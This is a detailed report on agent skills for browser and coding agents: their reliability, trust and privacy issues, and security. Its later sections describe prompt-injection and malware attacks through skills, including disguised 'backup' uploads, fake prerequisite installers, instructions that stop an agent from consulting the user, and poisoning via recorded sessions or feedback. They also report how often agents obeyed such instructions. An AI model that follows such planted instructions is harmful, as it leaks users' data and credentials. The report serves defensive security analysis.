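Success also depends on whether the skill is written as instructions or as a program. Qwen did best when it read the instructions and carried out the steps itself, because it recovered poorly when a program stopped partway. GPT-5 did slightly better with programs. When Wang and colleagues let Qwen choose between the two, it nearly always chose the program, and its success rate fell to 42.2%, below its score with no skills.

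A cheaper model can sometimes replace a stronger one on a routine task if a strong model or an expert wrote the skill. Strong models also benefit from skills (GPT-5.5 rose to 67.3% in SkillsBench), so the gap between models often remains when both have the same skills. These gains also give some support to Browserbase's argument that better models will still need skills, because even a very capable model has no information about a site's peculiarities until it encounters them.

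### Choosing the wrong skill

A skill library helps little if the agent picks the wrong skills from it. Wang and colleagues normally select skills by the address of the current page, then check that the page has the elements the skill needs. When they searched the same 591 skills as a single list, GPT-5's success rate dropped from 69.5% to 59.1%, about what it achieves with no skills. In a similar result from He and colleagues, SkillMigrator completed 39.2% of tasks when it matched skills by their text alone and ignored the page layout, against 38.5% for an agent without skills.

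An agent often has only a skill's name and description to choose by, and skills with similar descriptions may be written for pages that work differently. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that general agent skills lose much of their benefit when the agent has to choose which to load, and lose more when the choices include unsuitable skills from a collection of 34,000.

Most browser skills are tied to one website, so an agent on Craigslist can ignore skills written for Zillow. This offers some protection, but less on a site with several similar skills, such as the two Scout recipes in the last section.

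An agent can also limit the damage by treating a skill as advice. Jiang and colleagues tell the agent to trust the live page when it conflicts with the skill. When they made it follow the skill regardless, its success rate on the harder WebArena tasks fell from 81.4% to 77.5%.

### When the website changes

Even the right skill can fail if the site has changed since the skill was learned. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 355 tasks on GitLab, the online-shop software Magento and the publishing system WordPress. Agents learned skills on one version of a site and then used them on another. The second version was a later release with reorganised menus and pages for GitLab and Magento, and the same content in a different theme for WordPress. Some tests also altered page layouts and element labels, while others covered the page with a pop-up that the agent had to dismiss.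 Every task remained possible after these changes.

All four skill systems tested did worse when the sites changed. ASI, which stores its skills as short programs, completed 53.7% of tasks on the original sites, 41.8% on the new versions, and 15.8% on the new versions with a pop-up. Across all four systems, adding the pop-up to either version reduced the average success rate from 41.0% to 18.7% and increased the average number of steps from 8.5 to 12.0.

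Outdated skills explain only part of this. A pop-up gets in the way of any agent, and Chen and colleagues' main comparison has no agent without skills to show by how much. On the new versions with a pop-up, ASI called a skill in only about 1 in 20 tasks, and roughly a third of those calls failed. Failed calls therefore affected about 2 tasks in 100, while the pop-up lowered the success rate by 26 points. Most of that drop must have come from the agent's own difficulty with the pop-up.

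Chen and colleagues looked at Magento tasks that ASI had solved before the site changed but failed afterwards. In one task, the agent had to find the newest pending order. Its skill used a drop-down list to filter the orders, but after the change a table header was in that position. The agent kept trying to select an option from the header until it ran out of steps. Nine of the ten failures caused by altered layouts and labels ended this way, as did 26 of the 29 caused by pop-ups.

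Moving to a new version of Magento more often led to a quick failure. In one task, the agent had to total the last five completed orders. On the original version, it opened the list of orders and added them up correctly in five steps. On the new version, it reported an out-of-date figure after one action, without opening the list. In seven of the 13 failures in this group, the agent stopped before reaching its step limit.

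The quick failures are worse for the user because an agent that returns a plausible wrong number looks as though it has saved time. Running out of steps wastes money, but the problem is obvious and the failure can count towards retiring the skill. The Craigslist skill could also fail quickly if Craigslist began to ignore the postcode in a request. The agent would again get listings from the wrong city, with no error message.

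Chen and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the agent's skills unchanged. Before each action, it checks which of the possible actions the current page allows and has the model choose among them. This raised ASI's average success rate from 37.9% to 41.3%. It helped most with pop-ups on the original sites, where success rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. On the new versions of the sites with no other change, success rose only from 42.8% to 43.3%, so the check did little for skills that described an older site.

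## Who must be trusted when an agent runs a shared skill

Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder the coffee they bought last month from an online shop. The user is already logged in, and the shop has their address and card on file. The agent finds a shared skill for the shop with instructions to open the order history, pick the last order, press the button to buy it again and confirm. The agent no longer has to explore the shop's menus, but several people and companies who weren't involved in last month's order can now affect this one.

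The table lists the parties that must be trusted when an agent runs a shared skill. The browser provider is a company, such as Browserless, that runs the browser on its own machines. The table leaves out the company behind the agent's own model because that company receives the task with or without a skill.

| Party | What it can read | What it can change | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
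| Author of the skill | Nothing directly, but the skill can tell the agent to send data out | Every step the agent follows, including the item and delivery address | The text and scripts, if the user can open them; often not who the author is |
| Model that wrote the skill | The session of whoever did the task first | Which steps and warnings go into the skill | The finished text, but rarely the session behind it or the model's name |
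| Catalogue operator | Searches, installations and reports of whether a skill worked | The skill's text, its ranking and later versions | An earlier copy, for comparison; outside audits, where they exist |
| Hosted skill server or proxy | The site the agent is visiting and any request that passes through | The instructions and tools the model receives during the task | The agent's log of calls and replies; the code, if it is open |
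| Browser provider | The pages, whatever the agent types, and the login cookies | Any action in the session | The logs, recordings and saved logins that the provider makes available |
| Shop | The order, the account and the network address of the browser | The page, the prices and any tools it publishes | The order confirmation and order history |

One company can appear in several rows. Browserless, for example, runs the customer's browser, supplies the recipe and operates the software that wrote it. The customer has fewer companies to trust, but there is no outside party handling the data who might notice a problem. Someone who copies a file from Browse.sh and runs their own browser does not have to trust a browser provider.

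The hosted server has more influence than a catalogue because it can add text to the agent's input in the middle of a task. According to a copy of the Browserless server's README on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, some recipes are added automatically when a trigger occurs, such as a cookie banner. A proxy can go further by running code. The MoltBrowser proxy looks up community tools each time the agent opens a page, turns the stored definition of the chosen tool into browser code and runs it.

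Most of the evidence in the last column comes from the party the user is trying to check. The main exception is the order history, which comes from the shop, and the shop has no stake in the skill. The user could spot a wrong item or address there, though perhaps only after the parcel has left, but couldn't tell whether the skill had also sent their address to a stranger.

### Why the shop sees an ordinary customer

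A skill that orders from an online shop has no account there, so it uses the login cookie in the user's browser. When the agent clicks the order button, the browser sends the request with the cookie, and the shop accepts the order. Nothing in the request shows whether the user, the model or the skill's author chose the item.

A second proof of identity, such as Duo, doesn't help at this point because it protects the login, and the agent starts work after that.

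Hosted browsers can keep a user logged in for months. Browserless' *Authenticated Profiles* describes how a customer signs in once through a remote browser, completing any second login check by hand. Browserless saves the cookies and the site's other stored data, then restores them in later sessions before the agent's first step. The saved cookies include those marked HttpOnly, which even the site's own scripts can't read. Some sites log a user out if the browser's identifying details change, so Browserless can also save those details and reuse them. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes a similar service in *Using browser profiles*.

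Local browsers raise the same issue, because the Playwright MCP server keeps an agent logged in between runs unless the user starts it in an isolated mode that discards the cookies afterwards. With Browserless, logins also last from one tool call to the next within a task, so a recipe that the agent fetches halfway through runs in a browser that is already signed in.

A US appeals court recently had to decide who is acting when an agent shops this way. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can log into shopping accounts and place orders, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a temporary ban in March 2026. Perplexity had chosen not to send a label telling Amazon that an agent was in use. Amazon says Perplexity disguised the agent as a normal Chrome browser, according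 to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It concluded that, on the evidence so far, the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The lawsuit continues.

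The ruling may not extend to hosted browsers, which contact the shop from the provider's machine. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the technical design was critical. Comet contacts Amazon from the user's computer, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions. The case concerns laws against unauthorised computer access, and doesn't settle who pays for an order that a bad skill placed.

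### Reading listings and acting in an account

The Craigslist skill from earlier sections needs no login, and if it is wrong, the user sees the wrong guitars. A wrong or malicious reordering skill could buy fifty bags of coffee, send them to another address or read years of purchases. MoltBrowser's README includes both kinds of task. One of its example tools searches for projects on GitHub, and others post, reply and like on X, where a bad posting tool would publish under the user's name.

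However, the risk depends less on the skill's purpose than on what the agent can reach while using it. If the user has attached their everyday browser, a Craigslist skill could tell the agent to open the user's email, which would already be logged in. General agent skills often have even wider access. Snyk (2026), a security company that offers its own skill scanner, reports that a skill for the OpenClaw agent can by default use the command line, the user's files, stored credentials and messaging accounts. A search skill is low-risk only if the agent runs it without such access. A later section covers how to run skills this way.

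Hosted profiles make it easy to grant too much access by accident. A Browserless profile can hold logins and other data for up to 50 sites. Browserless also offers a command that copies login data from a user's Chrome profile and uploads it. The user can limit the upload to particular domains, but someone who skips that step in a hurry to reorder coffee might upload their bank login too. Browserless keeps an unused profile for 365 days.

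### What the provider learns from the session

Services that write skills from customers' sessions also receive information about those customers. Browserless logs each session's commands and addresses, and strips out credentials before saving a recipe. It tells customers that "nothing site-specific to you leaves that session" and refers them to its privacy policy for how it handles the data.

Browserless' *Privacy Policy* is hard to reconcile with that description. The company says it monitors the number, duration and general characteristics of sessions, but doesn't monitor or store "the content of the pages you visit or the detailed nature of your sessions". A list of commands and addresses seems to record the detailed nature of a session. The policy doesn't mention skills, so Browserless may have written it before it began collecting them, or may mean only data it keeps long term.

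An older version of Browserless' *Privacy Policy* ruled out storing "the sites you visit or the nature of your sessions". The newer wording is narrower, since a company could keep a list of sites without keeping the content of their pages. Changes to the policy take effect as soon as Browserless posts them. The company says it will announce material changes on the same page, but a customer needs a copy of the old text to see exactly what changed.

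Customers can check some of what Browserless holds. Browserless' *Account Tools* describes tools that list recent requests by target address, show which logins are saved and play back recorded sessions, such as a checkout. A recording plays without a network connection, so it must contain the pages. Presumably the policy's statement about page content doesn't cover recordings made for the customer. Customers can also download a saved profile, see which sites it covers and delete logins they no longer want in it.

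These tools would help a customer discover that an agent had visited an unexpected site, but they don't show whether Browserless turned a session into a recipe, or what the recipe contained before and after the clean-up. The download feature also lets anyone who obtains the customer's Browserless access token copy the saved logins.

Unbrowse keeps more of this data on the user's machine. Tham and colleagues' design stores encrypted credentials there and has the agent send requests to websites directly from the user's computer. According to Unbrowse's README (2026), automatic publishing is off by default. A user who turns it on can name sites that the program must never publish automatically and sites where it must ask first. Users can also turn off telemetry, the usage data that the program sends to its makers.

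Data kept local is still exposed to other programs on the same machine. Unbrowse writes daily plain-text logs that include cookie values. A malicious skill with access to the user's files could read these logs without opening the encrypted store. The README warns users to remove the cookie values before sharing a log.

Unbrowse's code for the user's machine is public, so a programmer can check what it collects and sends. The code for its marketplace is private, so users have to trust the company about what happens to the data there. Checking the public code helps only if the program doesn't change afterward. An automated audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *unbrowse* (2026), rated a version from March as high risk, partly because it silently updated itself every four hours. It also flagged that personal data could leak when the program captured and published a route. According to a later README,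 Unbrowse no longer updates itself while running, so a user who reads the code can keep using the version they read.

Other providers' terms can depend on the type of customer. Browser Use says in its *Privacy Policy* that it collects the text, files and images people submit to its agent. The policy doesn't cover personal data that Browser Use handles on behalf of a customer, which falls under a separate agreement. An employee whose company uses the service would need to see that agreement to know what Browser Use may do with their session.

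### How much risk a ten-cent saving can justify

The last section compared a skill's fee with the cost of working a site out again. The possible cost of a compromise belongs in the same comparison. Reusing a skill pays only if

f + p × L < g

where

- f is the fee per run,
- p is the added chance per run that the skill leads to a compromise,
- L is the loss if that happens, and
- g is the saving per run.

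The Craigslist skill saves $0.10, so with no fee, p must be below 0.10/L. To take two illustrative losses, p must be below 1 in 5,000 if a fraudulent order costs $500, and below 1 in 50,000 if the skill exposes an account worth $5,000. Unbrowse's maximum first-use fees of $0.035 would reduce the saving to $0.065, so p would have to be below about 1 in 7,700 for a $500 loss.

For a search in a browser with no logins, the loss might be $1 of wasted time, so the skill would be worth using even if it went wrong in almost one run in ten. The saving could also be larger than $0.10, which covers only the cost of running the agent. If the user values the time saved at another $0.90, the limit for a $500 loss rises to 1 run in 500.

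Nobody has measured p for browser skills. The nearest figure comes from general agent skills, where Snyk's reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in 76 of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, or 1.9%. Suppose someone picks one of those 3,984 skills at random and uses it 100 times, saving $10 in total. If every malicious skill caused one $500 loss, the expected loss would be $9.54, nearly as much as the saving. With a $5,000 loss, it would be about $95.

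This is only a rough guide to the danger. People don't choose skills at random, and Snyk's detectors found no malicious code in the top 100 skills on skills.sh. Snyk also doesn't assume that every malicious skill succeeds. But its reviewers examined only some of the skills by hand and may have missed other malicious ones.

A good track record is weak evidence about risks this small. A user would need roughly 15,000 runs without an incident to be 95% confident that p is below the limit of 1 in 5,000, and 150,000 for the limit of 1 in 50,000. Even if none of the 254 agents that followed Browser Use's Duo skill came to any harm, p could still be as high as 1 in 85 at the same confidence level. These figures assume that every run carries the same risk. An attacker who behaves well at first and attacks later would make the record look better than it should.

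### The risk without a skill

An agent without the skill can also be compromised, because it might explore the shop by reading product reviews and sellers' messages, any of which could contain a prompt injection. So p is the chance of compromise with the skill minus the chance without it. With invented numbers, if the chance is 1 in 4,000 with the skill and 1 in 10,000 without it, p is about 1 in 6,700. That is acceptable for a $500 loss, although 1 in 4,000 would not be.

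Using a skill could even reduce the agent's exposure to text written by strangers. A reordering skill that goes straight to the order history, for example, keeps the agent away from the reviews. The benefit is smaller for Craigslist, because the data address still returns titles that strangers wrote. Snyk found that 17.7% of general agent skills exposed the agent to outside content. Even a skill with no malicious code can fetch a poisoned page, and the agent may then follow the instructions on it. The skill doesn't add to this risk if the agent would have opened the page anyway.

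This argument works well for honest skills, but an agent is more likely to obey a malicious skill than a sentence in a coffee review. The shop also has a reason to remove harmful reviews from its own pages, but it has no control over a skill in someone else's catalogue.

### Whether other users make a skill safer

Sharing a skill also spreads the work of checking it. Suppose a malicious skill harms its users one at a time, each victim has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting it, and the catalogue withdraws it after the first report. It would harm ten users on average. That is one in ten if 100 people use the skill, but one in 1,000 if 10,000 do. A popular skill would then be safer for each user than an obscure one.

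The calculation fails if the attacker waits until the skill is popular and then harms all its users at once. It also depends on malicious skills being removed quickly, and eight of those Snyk confirmed were still available when it published its results.

Noticing a bad skill is harder, because providers mostly learn about them from votes and failure counts. A skill that reorders the right coffee but also copies the user's address would count as a success. Tham and colleagues acknowledge that someone could publish a route that sends an agent's inputs elsewhere. They expect its trust score to fall as failures accumulate, but a route that returns the right answer may not produce any. They also accept that an attacker could pass the initial check and redirect agents later. Their proposed defences include signed feedback and alerts for unusual destinations, neither of which existed when they wrote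 the paper. According to Unbrowse's later README, new submissions stay in a "shadow state" until there is some corroboration. This should catch routes that don't work, but it could miss malicious routes that do.

Users can also find problems that the failure counts miss by reading the skill. If one reader finds a problem in a Browse.sh file, every identical copy has it too. This is less true of a Browserless recipe, because its text can change after someone has read it.

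## Harmful instructions and code inside skills

A malicious skill can do harm through instructions the agent follows, a script it runs, or both. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes examples from public registries. A skill for sending email contained instructions to blind-copy an attacker on every message without asking or telling the user. A calculator skill included a script that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the user's machine.

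Both are general agent skills, as are nearly all the skills in the studies below, but the same methods could work in a browser skill. The instructions for reordering coffee could include a step that changes the delivery address, and a helper script could copy the browser's login cookies.

### Why instructions are hard to judge

A programmer who reads the calculator's script can tell that something is wrong, because a calculator has no reason to give a stranger control of the machine. Many harmful instructions look much more reasonable. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) adds a line to a presentation skill telling the agent to back up every changed file to "our central server". The agent should comply if the user's company runs that server and requires backups, but complying would leak the company's documents if it forbids transfers to unapproved servers.

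Whether an instruction in a browser skill is harmful can depend on what the skill is for. "After each order, send a copy of the confirmation to this address" is sensible in a skill for filing expenses, but in a skill for reordering coffee it could send the user's name and home address to a stranger. Someone who has only the skill's text may not be able to tell who would receive the copy.

Many defences against prompt injection separate instructions from data. The agent obeys its user and treats a web page or an email as material to read, so a command in the middle of an email is suspicious. Schmotz and colleagues argue that this separation doesn't work for skills, since a skill consists of instructions and an agent that ignored them would have no use for it. The agent has to work out which instructions are harmful, and that can depend on facts about the user that the skill doesn't contain.

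Attackers can also split an attack between a skill's instructions and its code, so neither part has to look malicious on its own. *MalSkillBench* includes skills whose instructions have the agent download or create a file that a script then loads and acts on.

### The study of 98,380 skills

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 general agent skills in January 2026 from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP. They narrowed these down in three stages:

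1. They searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords or downloads and runs a program. GPT-5.2 helped with the instructions, because harmful wording varies too much for fixed search terms. This stage picked out 4,287 skills.
2. They ran each of these several times in an isolated container, with a limit of 60 seconds and fake keys for the skill to steal. They recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. At this stage, 762 skills did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside server.
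3. Two researchers independently compared the behaviour of those 762 skills with their code and documentation. A skill counted as malicious only if both thought this at least probable.

This left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate security-related tools, such as password managers. After Liu and colleagues reported the 157, the registries removed or delisted all of them.

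The researchers labelled 632 uses of 13 attack techniques in the 157 skills, an average of four per skill. The most common were:

- downloading and running code from elsewhere (159)
- steering the agent's decisions, for example so that it doesn't warn the user (119)
- collecting passwords, keys and other credentials (112)
- sending data to an outside server (86)

Instructions to override the user's wishes or the agent's safety rules were less common (39), but they could matter a lot in a browser skill. One skill for the messaging service Slack banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. A shopping skill with the same ban could stop the agent from checking an order with the user before paying.

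About 84% of the 632 uses were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in script files. The attacks relied less on persuasion than this suggests. Only 209 uses involved manipulating the agent with words, so at least 323 of the 532 in SKILL.md were something else, presumably mostly commands for the agent to run.

In 115 of the 157 skills (73.2%), the researchers found hidden functions, which neither researcher could have inferred from the skill's public description. Nearly half of these functions were connections to undocumented network addresses, 18.4% were triggers that started the behaviour only under certain conditions, and 11.0% were disguised code. Comparing what a skill does with its description would therefore expose more of these attacks than looking for disguised code. It would still miss some, because in the other 42 skills at least one researcher thought the behaviour could be inferred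 from the documentation.

A single publisher created 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each impersonated a different brand and ran an installer from the attacker's server. All 85 shared 26 identical lines, including a promise that the user's credentials are never transmitted. These skills account for 58.5% of the labelled techniques, so the percentages above reflect this one campaign as much as the whole ecosystem. Without that publisher, the study would have found 72 malicious skills, about 0.07% of the collection. Brand impersonation would work well for browser skills, since most of them carry the name of a company that didn't write them.

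At least one of the remaining 72 may be a researcher's demonstration rather than an attack, picked up automatically by the registry from a public code repository. Liu and colleagues found this skill, a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines that make the agent run a "backup" script and upload the user's files. Its name, *Full Upload Injected PPTX*, and its method closely match the backup example in Skill-Inject.

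Liu and colleagues describe 157 as a lower bound, and the true number is hard to estimate. They reviewed a tenth of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and concluded that 93.2% of this sample contained dormant triggers that the 60-second runs hadn't set off. If that held for the rest, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, or 4% of the collection. But the review classed only 4.9% of the sample as legitimate tools. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that most of the 605 skills from the last stage, which are among the 4,130, were harmless. Finding a trigger by reading a skill is also weaker evidence than seeing the skill steal a key.

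### ClawHavoc

ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. In early February 2026, the security company Koi Security audited 2,857 of its skills and found 341 malicious ones, as The Hacker News reported. Of these, 335 used the same trick, in a campaign Koi named ClawHavoc.

The skills had ordinary purposes, such as summarising YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet, and their documentation looked professional. It included a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first. On Windows, this program came in a password-protected archive, and it recorded keystrokes and collected credentials. According to Snyk, attackers put a password on an archive so that security software can't inspect the contents. On a Mac, the user had to paste a script into the Terminal. The script eventually installed Atomic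 Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

The trick works because genuine skills have prerequisites too. Autobrowse needs an API key, and the skills on Browse.sh use Browserbase's own command-line program. Someone who has just installed three legitimate tools may not look closely at a fourth. The agent doesn't have to be fooled, because the user can run the installer, so a model that refuses every harmful instruction would not have stopped the whole campaign.

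Koi kept scanning as the marketplace grew, and in a 16 February update to *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, it raised the total to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The new categories included fake security scanners and browser automation agents. The browser automation agents are the closest the campaign is known to have come to browser skills.

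### Why the counts differ

Other companies published quite different figures. The security company Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. Antiy's later report, *ClawHavoc*, credits Koi with discovering the campaign, and MalSkillBench gives Antiy's own count as 1,184 skills.

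| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, early February 2026 | Some OpenClaw skills | Not given by Unit 42 | About 17% |
| Koi, early February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 on skills.rest and SkillsMP | 157 | 0.16% |

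Much of the variation in the reported shares of malicious skills comes from where and when researchers looked. Publishers upload their skills to ClawHub, whereas skills.rest and SkillsMP mainly index skills they find in public code repositories. An attacker who wanted victims quickly would probably choose ClawHub. Koi's second figure is lower than its first because the marketplace nearly quadrupled in size in about two weeks, while the number of malicious skills grew more slowly, though it still more than doubled.

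The standard of proof also varies. Snyk's count of 76 includes only skills it confirmed as malicious. It found a critical problem in 534 and some kind of flaw in 1,467. In its headline, Snyk calls all 1,467 "malicious payloads", although they include skills whose authors had left an API key in the text by mistake. Snyk also counts copies of a malicious skill separately if they appear under a new name or author.

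Snyk and Koi may disagree less than it appears from their totals. Snyk's detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of the skills on ClawHub, close to Koi's 11.9%. Nearly all of Koi's cases involved a suspicious download, so the two companies probably found many of the same skills, but Snyk confirmed fewer of them by hand.

Studies can also classify the same skill differently. Snyk found prompt injection in 91% of its confirmed cases, yet MalSkillBench describes it as nearly absent from the 703 malicious skills its researchers recovered from ClawHub. The difference is probably due to fake prerequisites, which 86.3% of the 703 used. Snyk treats such deceptive instructions as prompt injection, while MalSkillBench mostly classes them as malware delivery.

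None of these counts is a good measure of how many attackers there are, because two accounts published 81% of MalSkillBench's 703 skills. One more busy uploader could double a marketplace's total in a week. The risk to a particular user depends on whether they want the kind of skill that these few uploaders imitate. In MalSkillBench's collection, 247 of the 703 skills targeted cryptocurrency.

### How often agents obey

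A malicious skill on a registry does no harm if agents refuse to follow it. In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran malicious skills from public sources on four agents, which refused or ignored most of the harmful instructions. They and Schmotz and colleagues also tested more carefully written attacks. The rates below are for general agent skills and assume that the agent has already loaded the skill.

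| Study | What the skill contained | How often the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Schmotz and colleagues | A clearly harmful instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 8.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 15.9%, GPT-5.2 18.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 46.3%, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3% |
| Schmotz and colleagues | An ambiguous instruction, such as the backup | From 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
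| Jia and colleagues | Openly malicious commands | 0% on all ten models |
| Jia and colleagues | A harmful script with tailored instructions, 100 skills | Claude Sonnet 4.6 47.0%, GPT-5-mini 83.8%, MiniMax-M2.1 94.7%, GLM-4.7 97.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | The same method on newer models, 30 skills | GPT-5.4 28.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 29.2%, MiMo-V2.7 74.3%, DeepSeek-V4-flash 95.8% |

The gap between 0% and 68.3% for openly harmful instructions is probably due more to wording than to the different models the two groups tested. Jia and colleagues wrote bare commands into the skill, while Schmotz and colleagues made even their worst instructions fit the surrounding document. In one programming skill, for example, the steps of a ransomware attack appear as item seven in a list of good habits, under the pretext of keeping data secure.

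Schmotz and colleagues also tested whether a clear company policy helps agents handle ambiguous instructions. Across three models, agents carried out these instructions 46.8% of the time with no policy, 26.1% when the policy forbade the action, and 43.1% when the policy explicitly authorised it. Agents therefore failed to carry out authorised actions more than half the time. Making them more suspicious would reduce forbidden actions but also authorised ones.

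An attacker who could also write one sentence of the skill's description succeeded even more often, raising the rate for forbidden actions from 26.1% to 43.7%. Descriptions load at start-up, so the harmful action may already seem like a normal part of the skill when the agent has to decide whether to take it.

Moving the harmful step into a script also raised the attack success rate, from 53.8% to 71.8% for ambiguous attacks and from 53.7% to 62.8% for clearly harmful ones. The agent often ran the script without reading it first.

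Jia and colleagues added a harmful helper script to each of 100 real skills from ClawHub. A language model then rewrote the skills' instructions so that running the script seemed to be a required first step, and revised them if the test agent didn't run it. The average success rate, which measures only whether the script ran, was 80.7% on Claude Code and almost the same on OpenClaw. Whether the script could then steal anything would depend on the agent's permissions and network access.

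These rates also somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in practice, because the method could adapt the instructions to the model it was attacking. Someone who publishes a skill in a public catalogue doesn't know which model will load it. To test this situation, Jia and colleagues ran skills they had refined on GLM-4.7 unchanged on other models. The attack worked on 79.8% of tries with MiniMax-M2.1, 49.8% with GPT-5-mini and 35.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are probably more realistic for a shared skill.

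Stronger models generally resisted better, though not always. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, followed clearly harmful instructions less often than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest models in either study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer their companies' latest, so attacks could succeed less often on current models. But even at a 1% success rate, a malicious skill that 10,000 agents load would succeed about 100 times.

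MalSkillBench had a model write 3,757 malicious skills, ran them in a coding agent called OpenCode, and kept those that passed a check. The pass rates were 94.5% for attacks in code, 91.9% for attacks split between code and instructions, and 75.8% for attacks in instructions alone. These rates don't measure how often the agent obeyed, because the software could revise a failed skill up to three times, and an instruction-only skill also passed if the agent noticed the attack and refused. Agents may therefore have obeyed far fewer than 75.8% of the instruction-only skills.

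The results suggest that hiding an instruction makes it less effective. When the whole skill was a plausible cover for the attack, 89.7% passed. When the attack was in comments or invisible characters, only 62.5% passed, which means the agent often neither obeyed the instruction nor reacted to it.

An attack may need to succeed only once, because some malicious skills make lasting changes. MalSkillBench describes a ClawHub skill that added a command to the agent's settings. From then on, every new session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

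None of these experiments used a browser skill. The tasks involved documents, programming and data, and the attacks mostly targeted files and keys on the user's machine. The results for scripts have little relevance to a text recipe from a hosted server unless the agent can run code. The results for ambiguous instructions are more relevant, since an agent might accept a step such as a changed delivery address or an extra copy of a receipt.

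### Poisoning a skill through a recorded session

An attacker might also get an instruction into a browser skill by posting it on a website that agents visit, without publishing anything in a catalogue. Software writes many of these skills from records of what agents saw and did on websites.

Researchers have attacked agents through stored information. Schmotz and colleagues cite a successful 2024 attack on agents with memories. Palo Alto Networks warns, in remarks quoted by The Hacker News, that attackers could plant harmless-looking fragments in an agent's long-term memory, which the agent later combines into harmful instructions. A shared catalogue would extend this risk by passing one agent's notes to other people's agents. The claim that this could happen in a live catalogue is an inference from how the providers describe their systems.

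Suppose a Craigslist seller writes in a listing that searches from outside the city work only after the agent visits a certain page, which the seller controls. This could enter a skill in two ways:

- The agent ignores the sentence, but it remains in the record of the session. The model that writes the skill reads the record and mistakes the sentence for a fact about Craigslist.
- The agent obeys and visits the page, then completes its search. The record now shows the visit as one step of a successful task, and the model copies it into the recipe.

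The second version is harder to catch because the final skill may contain none of the attacker's words. It would also pass a test of whether the agent completed the task.

Some providers are more exposed than others. The record that Browser Use's second agent reads would normally include text from the page, and the company's filter checks only for private data. Autobrowse also reads records of its attempts, but repeating the task gives it some protection, since a sentence from one listing would probably not appear in searches for other items or cities. Text that appears on every attempt, such as a review at the top of a shop's page, would still look like a stable feature of the site.

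Browserless says it records commands and addresses rather than page text, so the first version may not work there. The log would still include a visit to the seller's page, though the company's checks on new recipes might catch it. Unbrowse works mainly from network requests, so a seller has less opportunity to insert a sentence, but the developers don't say what input they give the model that writes the accompanying instructions.

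A poisoned skill would be more useful to an attacker than a poisoned listing. A listing reaches only the agents that open it, and Craigslist can delete it. If the listing's malicious instruction gets into a skill, it reaches every agent that uses the skill, even after the listing is deleted. If Browser Use's Duo skill had contained a harmful step from the start and one in ten of the 254 later agents had followed it, about 25 would have been affected.

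Written feedback is a more direct route, because the agent that maintains Browser Use's skills edits them in response to the reasons given for negative votes. Customers presumably have a good deal of control over what their agents report, so a customer could have an agent complain about a working skill and propose a harmful correction. A hostile page that hijacked an agent could make it do the same without its user knowing.

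In the Duo skill, such a correction might look innocent. Suppose the maintaining agent receives a report that the button for not trusting the browser no longer responds and that the opposite one works. If the agent accepted the correction, later agents would still reach Canvas and vote for the new recipe, even though it might weaken the login check. The recipe would contain no private data, code or strange web address, so Browser Use's filter would have nothing to reject.

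The maintaining agent could catch this particular lie by trying the old button before changing the recipe, but Zunic doesn't say whether it does. The skill's earlier revisions came from reports of ordinary problems. An attacker would rely on the same process, and the provider may not be able to tell a false report from a true one by reading it.

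## How registries deliver harmful skills through names, rankings and updates

An attacker who has written a harmful skill still has to get it onto other people's agents. Suppose the skill reorders coffee from an online shop but also sends the customer's address to a stranger. After the attacker publishes it in a registry, it has to appear in searches for coffee skills, and the user or their agent has to choose it over its rivals. The user's software then installs it and may keep updating it. The attacker can influence each of these steps, often without breaking into anything.

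### Who published the skill

A publisher chooses a skill's name, description and contents, and the registry can check whether they have a right to the name. The official MCP Registry, which lists MCP servers rather than skill files, does this by reserving name prefixes, called namespaces, for individual publishers. Publishing under `io.github.alice` requires logging in to GitHub as alice, and publishing under `com.example` requires proving control of example.com, for instance by adding a DNS record. The registry stores a description of each server and a pointer to its software, and leaves scanning for malicious code to others.

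This stops a stranger from publishing as example.com, but not from buying a similar domain and proving control of it, so users still have to know which name is the right one. The attacker in the skills.sh case below had both a lookalike domain and a lookalike GitHub organisation, and could have passed either check under the lookalike name.

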